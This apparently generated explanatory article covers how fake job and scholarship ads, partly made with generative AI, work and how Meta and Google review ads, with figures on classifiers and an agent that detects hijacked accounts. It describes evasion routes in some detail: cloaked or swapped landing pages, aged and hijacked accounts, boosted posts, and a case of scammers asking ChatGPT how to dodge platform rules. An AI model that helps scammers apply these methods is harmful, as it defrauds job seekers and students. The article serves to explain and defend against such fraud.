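# Generated scam advertisements for jobs and scholarships, and the limits of automated ad review

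## How fake job and scholarship advertisements work

A scam advertisement is a paid advertisement whose buyer means to deceive people into giving up money, personal data or access to their devices. Many offer goods that never arrive or investments that do not exist, while others offer jobs or study funding. In a recruitment scam, criminals use a fake job offer to take fees, deposits, identity documents or account access from applicants. In a scholarship scam, they target students and their parents with a fake offer of study funding. Scammers can now use generative AI to write, illustrate and translate such offers cheaply. A generated advertisement is one whose text, image, voice or video comes wholly or partly from these tools.

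Platforms check ads before showing them, a process called ad review. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, relies primarily on automated tools that start reviewing an ad before it runs and may also examine the page it links to, according to its *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*. Scam ads still get through, and the US Federal Trade Commission cautions in its consumer alert *Are ads on social media vetted or checked for scams?* (2026) that platforms do not always thoroughly vet ads or the people who buy them. Generative tools make scam ads easier to produce. It is harder to tell whether they also make it easier to get those ads shown, because showing an ad requires several things that a text or image generator cannot produce. Much of the best evidence on this question concerns scam ads in general or investment scams, so applying it to job and scholarship scams requires some care.

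### Buying an ad

To buy an ad, a person opens an advertiser account on the platform, adds a payment method and uploads text, a picture or a video with a link to a landing page, the web page or chat that opens when a user clicks. The buyer also chooses whether the platform should aim for views, clicks or purchases, and describes the audience. For *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity*, commissioned by the British communications regulator Ofcom, Gurley and Allen (2026) interviewed seven former platform staff with experience of fraud and safety work. They list targeting by age, gender, location and interests, by email lists that the advertiser uploads, and by "lookalike" audiences of users who resemble a group the advertiser already has. According to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), scammers who buy ads get the same tools as any shop, at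 very little cost.

The platform runs an automatic auction whenever it has a space to fill, so paying does not guarantee a place. In the example in Google's *The ad auction*, someone searches for "pizza delivery". Google's system finds the ads whose keywords match, drops any that have failed review or that target another country, and then drops those whose score, called Ad Rank, is too low. It orders the rest by Ad Rank, which combines the bid with the quality of the ad and its landing page, the context of the search and other factors. An advertiser with a good ad can therefore beat a higher bidder and pay less for the position. On a social media feed, the platform also uses what it knows about the user. The factors Gurley and Allen mention are the price, an assessed quality of the ad, and the likelihood that this user will act on it. Each showing of an ad to one user counts as an impression.

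Ad auctions that take expected clicks into account favor offers such as $100 a day for liking posts, because plenty of people will click on them. Google's scoring of landing pages presumably offsets some of this advantage, but only where the page looks bad.

Some of what users call ads are not ads in this sense. Organic content is everything nobody paid the platform to show, such as ordinary posts, job listings and messages. Boosted posts and sponsored content fall between organic content and ads. A boosted post is organic content that its owner later pays the platform to show to more people. With sponsored content, the advertiser pays an influencer, and the platform may never learn of the deal. Gurley and Allen report that boosted posts can fall outside the responsibility of the team that polices ads, bypass the automated classifiers that screen ads, and be missing from the ad library, the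 public archive that most outside audits rely on. A scammer with a small budget may therefore do better to boost a post than to buy a conventional ad, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

One in three people who told the FTC that they had lost money to a job or business-opportunity scam in 2025 said the scam began on social media, but that figure covers posts and private messages as well as ads. Many job scams involve no ad. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes a network that texted job offers to seemingly random British phone numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator.

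### A recruitment scam, step by step

The cybersecurity company Group-IB traced a job scam that starts with ads on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Telegram. Its researchers identified more than 1,500 of these ads aimed at the Middle East and North Africa in 2025, and think the real number is much larger. The ads offer 10 to 170 dollars for simple tasks, such as liking posts or filling in surveys, that take five to ten minutes each on a phone. The scammers use the names and logos of online marketplaces, banks and ministries, write in the local dialect and quote the pay in local currency.

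Clicking the ad opens a fake website with invented testimonials and a notice that few positions remain. The site sends the applicant to WhatsApp, where a "recruiter" takes a name, a phone number and banking details, asks a few casual questions, and decides whether the person is worth pursuing. The recruiter has the applicant register on a second fake site, presented as the work portal, then hands them over to a "manager" on Telegram. The manager assigns jobs that sound like marketing for a famous brand. The applicant must deposit money to start each job, in return for a cut of about 10 to 20 percent. A small first payout arrives, which makes the next, larger deposit seem safe. After a big deposit, the payments stop, the channels disappear and the scammers block the victim.

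A task scam is a recruitment scam in which scammers pay small amounts for simple online tasks, then demand deposits to unlock more. A 2024 FTC analysis of complaints described apps that assign tasks in sets of forty and show a commission growing with every click. At some point the worker has to deposit money to finish the set, and may do so because refusing seems to mean losing everything earned so far. Scammers may invite a worker who hesitates into a group chat, where fake colleagues tell success stories.

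OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes a group of since-banned accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that scammers used to translate messages between Urdu and English. A "mentor" gave each recruit a training account and assigned 25 to 35 product reviews a day, let the displayed earnings climb quickly, and then asked for an "activation fee" before any withdrawal. The mentors urged people to borrow the money from friends or family if they had to. Many targets were sceptical, and OpenAI thought the scam probably worked on few of them, though some seem to have paid.

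Other recruitment scams don't ask for a deposit. *Rise in fake job and recruitment scams on social media* (2026), published on the government cyber-safety site Own Your Online, includes a New Zealand Police description of one that uses a malicious app. People answered job ads or recruitment posts on platforms such as Facebook, moved to WhatsApp or Telegram, and installed an app as part of the supposed application. The phone then froze or displayed what looked like a system update while the scammers may have been collecting passwords and banking details. Some people lost money from their accounts, and others had to reset or replace their phones. Even an applicant who pays nothing and installs nothing may have handed over a name, a phone number and bank details, which in Group-IB's view scammers add to a stock of identities for later fraud.

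The worst outcome for an applicant may be getting a real job in a scam operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that press reports have linked to scam compounds. Its members generated social media ads for "chatter" jobs there that offered flights, meals, accommodation and work permits. Other conversations in the same network dealt with workers' debts, disciplinary fines, detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish what had happened to any particular person, but the pattern is consistent with applicants being forced to scam others.

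### Scholarship scams

Scholarship scams usually have fewer stages than job scams. According to the FTC, they often begin with a social media post, email or letter that may look like a personal invitation. The scammer claims that the reader has won an award or is a "finalist" in a competition they never entered, then asks for a "processing cost" or "redemption fee", or for a card or bank account number to "confirm eligibility". If the reader gives an account number, the company debits the account without consent. Some scammers offer a money-back guarantee with conditions that no one can meet. Many provide nothing in return for the fee.

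Some scammers want applicants' data instead of a fee, and they collect it through the application form. *FACT CHECK* (2026), by the Philippine fact-checking group VERA Files, describes AI-generated videos in which a news anchor invited parents to register online for nonexistent "school incentives" of 8,000 or 10,000 pesos. The people behind the page were after personal data, and they also earned commission through a shopping link. Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Police Warn Public Against Fake Scholarship Scams, Money Mule Fraud* reports a police warning that criminals use fake scholarship offers to get hold of bank accounts and run illegal transactions through them.

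The Philippine videos were organic posts on a Facebook page, but similar scams also appear as paid posts. Shuaibu's *How Facebook-sponsored posts aid falsified information* describes an investigation by the Nigerian newspaper *Daily Trust on Sunday*, which found sponsored Facebook posts that offered free scholarships and jobs and led to malicious websites.

### Why the ad alone reveals so little

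A user or reviewer who sees only the ad has little evidence of whether it is fake. Honest employers also promise money, honest foundations also ask applicants for personal details, and a small charity or a firm hiring abroad may be as unfamiliar to the reader as a company invented by a scammer. Charging a fee does not prove fraud either. The FTC acknowledges that legitimate companies sell lists of scholarships or charge upfront to match a student against a database, but says they never guarantee an award.

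The clearer signs come later in the scam, in a private chat. Group-IB advises that no legitimate company or ministry asks for identity documents, bank details or deposits before offering an interview. Gurley and Allen's interviewees said that platforms tend to include only "one click" in their fraud evaluations, meaning the landing page. In the Middle Eastern scheme, that click leads to a website with some testimonials, and the demand for a deposit comes two messaging apps and a second website later.

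Some ads are obviously suspicious. The senders in OpenAI's text-message case offered more than $5 for a single TikTok like, when some online sellers charged under $10 for a thousand. A platform can also ask a ministry or a marketplace whether it is really hiring. But a scammer can easily lower the promised pay or remove a telltale phrase. Generosity is an especially poor test for scholarships, because real ones also give students large sums they never have to repay. A filter strict enough to block every offer that sounds too good would also block real ones, an error reviewers call a false positive.

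### What generative tools supply, and what they don't

Victims of these schemes see mostly words and pictures, and generative AI can now make nearly all of them. The operators in OpenAI's text-message case worked in Chinese and wrote to their recruits in English, Spanish, German, Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. The Poipet network generated job-ad pictures, forged passports and a fake trading screen. The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *FraudGram* (2026) describes callers who use AI-generated voices to pose as government agencies and schools, mostly to people with student loans. VERA Files counted over 3.4 million views of one Philippine Facebook page's AI-generated videos about a student benefit, with no sign that the page had paid for the views.

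OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes several fraud networks that, in the company's view, mostly used AI to save labour within their existing methods. One group translated an entire WhatsApp conversation among half a dozen imaginary investors in a single block, then acted it out in front of the target. OpenAI sees only what scammers do with its own products, so its cases are probably better evidence of which tasks scammers give a chatbot than of how common the practice is.

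A well-written ad still needs an account to run from and someone to pay for it. Gurley and Allen describe platforms comparing an advertiser's IP address, devices and payment methods with those of accounts they have already caught. Their interviewees blame repeat offenders for most fraudulent ads, and recommend phone and address checks and a delay before a new account can reach a large audience. A scammer may get around these measures by using somebody else's account. In Ghana, DUBAWA's fact-checkers found an ad for an investment scam running from the verified Facebook account of the British Olympic taekwondo athlete Bianca Walkden.

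Handling the replies also takes labor, because a successful ad brings in hundreds of people who each need a recruiter and then a manager, sometimes for weeks. The records of salaries, debts and fines in Poipet suggest that people still did most of this work in 2026, some of them probably against their will. That may change. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators combined hand-written prompts with an automated chatbot that talked to the targets, a combination OpenAI called unusual.

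In one case from 2025, operators of an investment scam, very probably in Nigeria, used ChatGPT for help with both preparing an ad and getting it shown. They asked how to reach wealthy people in Latin America through social media ads, how to mask their location and how to avoid the platforms' restrictions. They also had the model check their draft ad against a platform's public terms of service. OpenAI did not report whether the platform accepted the ad.

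## How platforms review advertisements

Platforms check advertisers in several stages, some before an ad runs and some long afterwards. The companies describe parts of this process in help pages, press releases and engineering papers. Former staff have described other parts, especially the seven whom Gurley and Allen interviewed in ten hour-long sessions in 2025. Some of what they said may be out of date, but they talked about costs and leniency, which companies seldom discuss in public.

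### The account and its payment details

Review can begin when someone opens an advertiser account, before there is an ad to review. The interviewees regard a match with the device, IP address or payment details of a banned account as the strongest evidence of fraud at this stage. Rodriguez (2025), Google's ads safety manager, reports in *Our 2024 Ads Safety Report shows how we use AI* that language models help the company spot warning signs during account setup, such as illegitimate payment information.

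Other signals are weaker on their own, because honest advertisers also move house, run family businesses from several IP addresses, and replace their credit cards. A new account that suddenly spends a lot may belong to a scammer or to a shop that has just opened. Platforms want the shop's money, so they seldom act on a new account unless the fraud is obvious, and some wait until users complain. One of Gurley and Allen's interviewees said that platforms leave ads "not disapproved" rather than approving them.

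Scammers prepare their accounts to pass these checks. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* lists account age among the signals that Google's models analyze, so an old account has some value to scammers. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that were mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta thinks the makers were probably storing them to use once they had aged. A banned scammer can also get past payment checks with new details, because many platforms accept prepaid cards and other single-use payment methods.

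Meta argues that checks on behavior and technical traces catch bad actors no matter how convincing their generated content is. That seems right, since improving the text of a job ad doesn't change the device it comes from. But Meta also calls the defenders' advantage "likely not indefinite", mainly because AI agents may soon carry out long sequences of steps without a human operator. As of August 2026, Meta had not seen hostile groups use such agents widely.

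### Advertiser verification

In advertiser verification, a platform checks the identity of the person or business paying for an ad. It typically asks for a legal business name, phone number, website and email address, along with a business license or articles of incorporation. It may check the business number with the country of registration or look the firm up in a purchased database of known businesses, and it compares the payment details with the other information provided.

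Most advertisers have not had to complete full verification. Gurley and Allen report that platforms often require it for ads for loans, mortgages, insurance, investments and credit cards, and that laws in several countries require it for financial ads. Platforms sometimes also require it after an advertiser breaks a rule. Job and scholarship ads are not among those that commonly trigger a check, which suggests that on many platforms a new advertiser could run a fake job offer without proving who they are, at least until the platform finds a violation.

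Meta's criteria are broader. According to Meta (2026), an advertiser may have to verify depending on where its ads run, whether it has broken rules before, and whether that type of ad is prone to abuse. Meta does not list these types, so it is unclear whether they include job ads. The company wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March, and says the rest will come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop.

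How much Meta's advertiser verification target protects job seekers depends on how the company decides which advertisers are low-risk. Because the target is measured in revenue, it gives the most weight to big spenders. A recruitment scammer who spends a few hundred dollars barely affects the percentage and could in principle stay unverified after Meta reaches its goal.

Verifying an advertiser is cheap. One interviewee put an identity check at about a dollar, and sending a security code by text message costs only half a cent. Platforms lose more when honest advertisers give up halfway because they dislike handing over documents or can't be bothered. When a customer disputes a card payment to a shop, the payment processor charges the shop a fee. Platforms avoid this fee when someone pays a fake recruiter, because that person has no purchase from the platform to dispute.

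Even a thorough check shows only who is paying for an ad, and the job may still be fake. Scammers can register a real company in a country with lax rules, and some firms exist to act as intermediaries between businesses and platforms. It is also hard to confirm that a person has authority to act for a company. One interviewee said platforms generally don't make a company prove that it controls an asset such as the website its ad links to, though it could do so by placing a file or tag on the site. A scammer who takes over a verified account, as in the case of the taekwondo athlete, also gains its verification.

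### Machine review before the ad runs

Software examines an ad once the advertiser submits it. Meta usually finishes within 24 hours and may look at the images, video, text, targeting choices and landing page. By the end of 2025, Google instantly reviewed most new Responsive Search Ads and blocked the harmful ones at submission. Google assembles these ads from headlines and descriptions the advertiser supplies. Keerat Sharma, who runs ads privacy and safety at Google, told the Associated Press (2026) that analyzing an ad's contents used to take from a few seconds to minutes or longer, and can now take milliseconds.

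Review systems can block legitimate ads or approve scams. Precision is the share of blocked ads that are scams, and recall is the share of scam ads that the system blocks. A stricter system usually has higher recall and lower precision, and the balance between them depends heavily on how rare scams are among the ads under review.

Language models can judge an ad in context better than keyword filters, but in 2024 running one on every ad cost too much. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google limited which ads its model reviewed. Starting with 400 million image ads from a 30-day period, the team used cheaper tools to select those that resembled known violations, came from accounts with a record of violations, or received a high score from an older classifier. The team measured resemblance with embeddings, lists of numbers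 that a trained network assigns to images so that similar images get similar numbers.

The team then dropped duplicates and inactive ads and sampled the rest for variety, which left about 400,000 images, or 0.1% of the total. The language model answered a yes-or-no question about each image, such as whether it contained sexually suggestive content. The system copied each answer to near-identical images, which doubled the number of ads marked as violations, and used all the answers to find suspected violations for the next round. The method labeled about twice as many images as an older type of model, with better precision, and helped remove more than 15% of the rule-breaking impressions among image ads.

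Google tested this method on its policy against sexual content, where the picture itself is usually the evidence. In a job scam, a picture of a smiling recruiter doesn't show that the ad is fraudulent. Copying verdicts also works best against scammers who reuse their pictures. Someone who generates a new image for each ad would probably escape the near-duplicate match, though perhaps not the looser search for similar images.

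Wallace, Dogra and colleagues (2024) observe in *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* that bad advertisers submit many similar ads in the hope that some get through. Their system therefore assessed each advertiser as a whole, gathering a selection of its ads, its targeting choices, facts about its website's domain, and any entry in Google's database of companies and other entities. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google language model, then used this information and anything it had learned about the brand in training to summarize the business and assess whether it was likely to break the policy.

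On a small hand-labeled test set, again for the sexual-content policy, the model identified good advertisers with 97% precision and 95% recall, so 3% of the advertisers it cleared were violators. The purpose was to stop over-flagging honest advertisers, so these figures measure how well the model cleared them. Job ads would probably be harder, because the model may know nothing about a small employer, and a scammer who copies a ministry's name and logo also takes on part of the ministry's profile.

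### Teaching a model a new rule

A platform also needs expert-labeled examples to train its models on each new policy and each new kind of scam. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta collects them. Policy staff label a few hundred cases, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Collecting a few thousand good labels usually takes several months, and a scammer can change an ad much faster than that.

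They addressed this with reinforcement learning. The model answers the same case many times, a scoring rule rates each answer, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. At first they rewarded only a correct final label, and the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, followed by a verdict. They then added rewards for format, for length, and for reasoning that a second language model (or a human) judged faithful to the policy.

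On one task these changes raised a small model's precision from 0.43 to 0.54 and its recall from 0.58 to 0.71. Nearly half of the items it flagged still broke no rules, and it missed almost three in ten violations. The gain in speed is more impressive, because models that learned this way from a few hundred examples often matched or beat conventionally trained models that had learned from tens of thousands. On one task, 61 well-chosen examples were enough.

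Automatic blocking requires few false alarms, so the team also measured recall at 90% precision, which is the share of violations the model catches when nine in ten of its flags must be correct. The result depended heavily on the method. On another task, recall rose from 0.05 to 0.59 when the model made a first decision, answered some narrower questions and then decided again. The three tasks came from Meta's real moderation work, but Liu and colleagues do not say that any involved scam ads.

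### Landing pages that change

Automated review also covers the landing page, but scammers have at least two ways around it. They can show a harmless page to the platform's systems and a different one to everybody else. They can also submit an honest-looking ad and page, wait for approval, and then replace them with the scam versions. Some of Gurley and Allen's interviewees suggested bringing in outside specialists, who know more about hidden code and redirects than most platform staff.

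A job scammer may not need either trick, since most platforms check only that first page and the demand for money usually comes later.

### The auction and checks on live ads

An ad that passes review enters the auction and starts to collect impressions. The auction isn't a safety check, although a platform can charge advertisers it suspects higher prices. According to internal documents that Reuters reported on in 2025, Meta banned advertisers only if its systems rated them at least 95% likely to be committing fraud, and charged other suspects more.

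Meta may check an ad again after it goes live, and larger platforms regularly examine random samples of impressions along with the most viewed ads. Both methods can miss small campaigns. One interviewee said that illegal sellers want "1000 highly targeted views in 10 minutes" and then to disappear. A recruitment scammer who needs only a few dozen replies could work the same way.

Users can also report ads, and Google says that Gemini helped it act on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024. But reports of fraud tend to come late. Gurley and Allen give the example of a buyer who discovers the fraud when a parcel arrives two weeks after the order, and can no longer find the ad. Victims of task scams may also report late, since they may believe in the job until the payments stop. People whose data a scammer has sold may never know. The interviewees proposed letting users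 look up the ads they have seen so they could report them later.

Meta has begun to look for scams in private chats as well as in ads. If a Messenger chat with a new contact resembles a common scam, such as a suspicious job offer, Meta warns the user and offers to have an AI system review the recent messages. Recruitment scams are probably easier to catch in the chat than in the ad, because that is where the scammer asks for money. But the AI review happens only if the user agrees, and the recruiters in Group-IB's investigation used WhatsApp and Telegram, which the Messenger check doesn't cover.

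### Human reviewers and hijacked accounts

Automated systems can queue uncertain cases for human review. Gurley and Allen estimate that an ad reviewer costs about £17,250 a year on average, ranging from £11,500 in India to £23,000 in Dublin, and think an internal ad platform needs at least 10 to 50 reviewers. Reviewers often lack the local knowledge to judge ads from other countries, and scam ads are much more common in some countries and languages than in others.

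Meta has published an unusually direct comparison of people and machines at the difficult task of detecting hijacked business ad accounts. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from abusive accounts, whose rightful owners run the bad ads themselves. The ads can look identical in both cases, but the platform should return a hijacked account to its owner and penalize an abusive one.

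One review agent was a language model that could call software tools and was given a checklist that human experts use. In at most 25 steps, it could look up the age of the linked website, the account's payment patterns and the countries the account targeted, among other things. It was instructed to assume that an account was not hijacked unless the evidence was strong. It reported a verdict and its findings on each point of the checklist.

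The team then tried ignoring the agent's verdict and keeping its findings. A separate decision stage combined those findings using logical rules learned from labeled cases and a simple probability model. The results below are for 397 difficult accounts, 50 of them hijacked. The human reviewers' counts were calculated from their precision and recall.

| Who decided | Precision | Recall | Hijacked accounts caught | Honest or merely abusive accounts flagged |
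|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.250 | 0.920 | 46 of 50 | 138 |
| Agent's findings plus decision stage | 0.446 | 0.660 | 33 of 50 | 41 |
| Human reviewers | 0.510 | 0.520 | 26 of 50 | 25 |

The agent found nearly every hijacked account but wrongly flagged far too many others. In 109 of its 138 false alarms, a business had changed its ads, language or target market for reasons experts judged legitimate. The decision stage removed most of these errors but also cleared 13 hijacked accounts that the agent had caught. Its overall score was slightly higher than that of the human reviewers, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

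The trained, outsourced human reviewers missed almost half of the hijacked accounts. Experts set the correct answers, and the reviewers agreed with them in 84% of cases on this set. Sending uncertain cases to ordinary reviewers evidently doesn't settle them.

Precision also depends heavily on how hard the cases are and how common hijacked accounts are. On an easier set in which about 70% of the accounts were hijacked, the same agent reached a precision of 0.81. The sample of difficult cases was small, and the team used only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without testing whether a stronger one would judge better. The team studied hijacked accounts rather than fake job offers, but the main difficulty is the same for both, because honest advertisers often do things that look suspicious.

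The system takes about 175 seconds per account and spends nearly all of that time waiting for tools. This is fast enough for a queue of doubtful accounts but far too slow for checking every ad at submission. Meta lets the system decide routine cases automatically and keeps human reviewers only for some accounts that it manages directly, where a wrong decision would do the most damage to a real business.

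### Strikes and bans

A platform that catches an advertiser breaking the rules has milder options than a ban, such as sending a reminder of the policy, limiting how much the account posts, freezing payments or asking for identification again. Gurley and Allen describe suspension as a last resort, because it costs the platform revenue and punishes the victim if someone has hijacked the account.

The interviewees thought platforms issued strikes readily but were slow to act on them. They said a user might lose an account after posting one piece of illegal content but keep it after posting 15 pieces of fraudulent content. They were recalling the number from memory, and it may not match any platform's written rule, but it fits their other remarks that fraud ranked low among violations.

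Platforms can also ban legitimate businesses by mistake. If a small firm hires a consultant who has run fraudulent ads elsewhere, and that person is one of only two administrators on its account, the whole account looks suspect. Large advertisers have so many administrators that one person's bad record hardly stands out. Google says it cut wrongful suspensions by 80% in 2025, but it did not say how many there had been.

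Google's best evidence that bans work concerns scam ads that use AI-generated likenesses of public figures. Rodriguez writes that the company responded by assembling more than 100 experts and changing its misrepresentation policy so that it could suspend the advertisers behind these ads. It permanently suspended over 700,000 accounts, and reports of such ads fell by 90% in 2024. The true fall was probably smaller, because people report only the fakes they recognize and the fakes were getting better, but this probably doesn't explain most of the drop.

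The same approach might work on recruitment scams that use the name of a real bank or ministry, since the real organization has reason to complain. When the employer is invented, there is no such organization to complain. Some banned operators will also move elsewhere. Meta says in its threat report that disruption tends to displace threats and rarely eliminates them.

### Outside ad networks and boosted posts

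Google, Facebook and Amazon run their own ad systems and together took 78% of the world's digital ad revenue in 2022, according to Gurley and Allen. These companies can see everything from the advertiser's device to the true address of the landing page. Many smaller platforms and websites instead fill their ad space through outside networks. One company offers the site's space for sale, a second runs the exchange that auctions it, and a third bids on behalf of advertisers.

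The site may know very little about who bought an ad, because its data often names only the last company in the chain of sale, which may be a reseller with thousands of clients. If scam ads arrive through a large reseller, the site can complain or block the reseller, but blocking it also means losing the honest ads and their revenue. AppNexus, an ad technology company, did drop a third of its customers in 2014 over suspected fraud. Interviewees favored a shared public list of ad buyers, which would let a site block individual advertisers.

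On the large platforms, boosted posts may skip the classifiers that screen ordinary ads. The Integrity Institute, the think tank that published Gurley and Allen's work, has studied how Russia used boosted posts to interfere in Moldova's elections, where the posts received less moderation and less attention from researchers. Gurley and Allen say fraudsters use similar methods.

### What removal totals leave out

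Google blocked or removed over 8.3 billion ads and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. Of these, 602 million ads and 4 million accounts were linked to scams. Google also says it caught over 99% of policy-violating ads before they ran. Meta removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Neither company says how many of these ads offered jobs or scholarships.

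None of these numbers shows how many scam ads reached users. Google's 99% is a share of the 8.3 billion ads it caught, so it leaves out the ads Google missed. Google would have reported catching the same 602 million scam ads in 2025 whether it had missed another 6 million and stopped about 99% of all scam ads, or missed another 600 million and stopped about half. Even if the 99% figure is accurate, as many as 83 million rule-breaking ads of all kinds could have run before Google removed them.

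Meta's 92% figure counts ads removed before anyone reported them, which can include ads that ran for a week and reached thousands of people. Victims of job scams often recognize the fraud late or never, so these ads can do a good deal of harm while drawing few reports. Total removals can rise either because a platform has improved its detection or because scammers have submitted more ads.

A similar problem affects the error rates. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That is a share of all content, most of which gives no reason for removal. It does not show the precision of Meta's enforcement, which is the share of removals that were correct.

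A more informative measure is prevalence, the share of all impressions that go to violating content. Platforms estimate it by having reviewers check a random sample. Meta publishes prevalence for several harms, such as violent and graphic content, which made up about 0.15% to 0.16% of views on Facebook at the end of 2025. It gave no such figure for scam ads, but said its scam data would become more comprehensive in future reports. Gurley and Allen's interviewees said that large platforms typically measure prevalence internally, and they wanted companies to publish it along with the revenue from violating ads and the number of views those ads receive before removal.

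Publishing prevalence would give a company an incentive to narrow its definition of a violation, since that lowers the number. One interviewee gave the example of a rule against ads that lead to "ad farms", sites that exist only to show more ads. If the company changed its internal definition of an ad farm from a page with 30% advertising to one with 80%, prevalence would drop even though users saw the same pages. The interviewees therefore wanted regulators and researchers to have access to the full history of definitions and reviewer guidelines. Job ads are also harder to measure, because reviewers who follow an ad only as far as its landing page will count many recruitment scams as honest.

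## What cheap generation should change, in theory

Cheap generation could let scammers submit more ads, try more versions of each ad, or run scams that used to be too small to be profitable. Simple arithmetic helps show how much each change should matter and what a platform can do about it. The prices and percentages in the worked examples are invented, not estimated, and show only how the quantities depend on each other.

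### More ads

Suppose advertisers submit 1,000,000 ads to a platform and 2% of them, or 20,000, are scams. Ad review blocks 90% of the scams and 1% of the honest ads. It therefore blocks 18,000 scam ads, lets 2,000 run, and wrongly blocks 9,800 of the 980,000 honest ads. Of the 27,800 ads it blocks, 18,000 are scams, a precision of about 65%.

So more than a third of the blocked ads are honest, even though review wrongly blocks only one honest ad in a hundred. This happens because honest ads outnumber scam ads by 49 to one. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same point about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks, and concludes that false alarms are the limiting factor for such systems. Precision falls as scams become rarer. If only 0.2% of the ads were scams, the same review system would have a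 precision of about 15%.

If generative tools let scammers submit ten times as many ads while honest advertisers submit the same number, 20,000 scam ads run instead of 2,000 at the same recall. Review would look more accurate, because a larger share of the blocked ads would be scams, raising precision to about 95%. To get back to 2,000, the platform would have to raise its recall from 90% to 99%.

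The number of scam ads that run is only a rough guide to the harm they do, though. Advertisers bid for impressions in auctions, so a scammer who splits $500 across ten ads probably buys about as many impressions as one who spends it all on a single ad. Ten times as many scam ads would get ten times as much exposure only if scammers also spent ten times as much, or if the new ads attracted enough clicks to win auctions at lower prices.

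### More versions of the same ad

Suppose each version of a fake job ad has a 5% chance of passing review, independently of the others. The chance that 20 versions all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the scammer has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Writing and illustrating 20 different ads used to take real work, and a generator can now do it in minutes.

If the platform closes the account at the first rejection, the scammer gets one try and the chance stays at 5%, however many versions are ready to go. A more lenient platform falls somewhere in between. Three tries give a 14% chance and 15 tries give 54%. (Fifteen is the number of fraudulent posts that Gurley and Allen's interviewees thought an account might survive.)

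Closing an account only helps if the scammer can't easily open another one. A scammer with 20 accounts and one version in each is back at 64%. The platform therefore has to connect accounts that share a device, a payment card or a landing page, and treat a rejection in one as a reason to reject the rest. Verified identities make this easier. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that Google ties a serious suspension to the advertiser's verified identity, so a new email address is no longer enough to return. Over 90% of the ads people saw on Google in 2024 came from verified advertisers.

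The assumption that each ad has an independent chance of passing review may not hold. Twenty ads with newly generated pictures may still lead to the same website and the same WhatsApp number. Review can also have a fixed blind spot. The scammer then only has to find one version that passes and make more like it, so the platform needs to look for ads related to those it approved by mistake as well as those it rejected.

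Google's recent totals may reflect this kind of multiplication, but they cover every kind of violation. Google blocked or removed 63% more ads in 2025 than in 2024 but suspended 36% fewer accounts, so the number of blocked ads per suspended account rose from about 130 to 333. PPC Land suspects that Google's models now block some ads that they would once have restricted, which would explain at least some of the change. The number of restricted ads fell from 9.1 billion to 4.8 billion, and the combined number of blocked and restricted ads fell from 14.2 billion to 13.1 billion.

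According to EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers*, Google also credits the fall in wrongful suspensions partly to enforcing its policies at a more granular level. This may mean that it now rejects a single ad where it once closed the account, which is better for honest advertisers. But if scammers' accounts also survive more rejections, scammers get more tries, which in the example above raises their chance of success from 5% to 64%. Google has not published how many rejections a scammer's account typically survives.

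### Whether a scam pays

A scammer makes money on average when *pR* > *A* + *c*, where *p* is the chance that the ad runs, *R* is the net return from an ad that runs, *A* is the cost of an account to run it from, and *c* is the cost of making the ad. If *p* is 5% and *R* is $1,000, each attempt brings in $50 on average. If an account costs $40 and a hand-made ad costs $20, the scammer loses $10 per attempt. If a generator cuts that $20 to $0.10, the scammer makes $9.90. If the platform then makes accounts harder to get and their cost rises to $60, the scammer loses $10.10.

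This assumes that a rejection closes the account. The table also covers a scammer who gets up to 20 tries from one account, making the ads one at a time and stopping when one runs.

| Cost of account | Cost of each ad | Average profit if one rejection closes the account | Average profit with up to 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20 | −$10 | $345 |
| $40 | $0.10 | $9.90 | $600 |
| $60 | $0.10 | −$10.10 | $580 |

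With 20 tries, the scam is profitable even with hand-made ads, and raising the cost of an account by $20 cuts the profit by only about 3%. So a platform gains little from making accounts expensive if it tolerates repeated rejections. Closing accounts quickly also does little if new ones cost almost nothing.

Cheaper ads can also help a scammer only so much, because cutting *c* can never save more than *c*, and *c* has probably fallen about as far as it can. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a study of scam emails tailored to their targets' public social media posts, one email cost between 0.2 and 0.4 cents to generate, and under one cent even in the most expensive setting. Pictures and video cost more than text, but a scammer who already pays a few cents per ad gains almost nothing from another price cut.

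Better ads may matter more than cheaper ones. If a better ad has a 7% chance of passing instead of 5%, the scammer's average takings per ad rise from $50 to $70. That $20 gain equals the entire saving from not making the ad by hand. A better ad might also raise *R* by bringing in more replies.

Cheaper ads also make smaller scams worth running. If an account costs $40 and an ad costs $20, each ad that runs must bring in at least $1,200 for the scammer to break even. If an ad costs $0.10, $802 is enough. This could matter for scholarship scams, where the "processing cost" is often small and a single ad may not bring in much.

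### When to ban an advertiser

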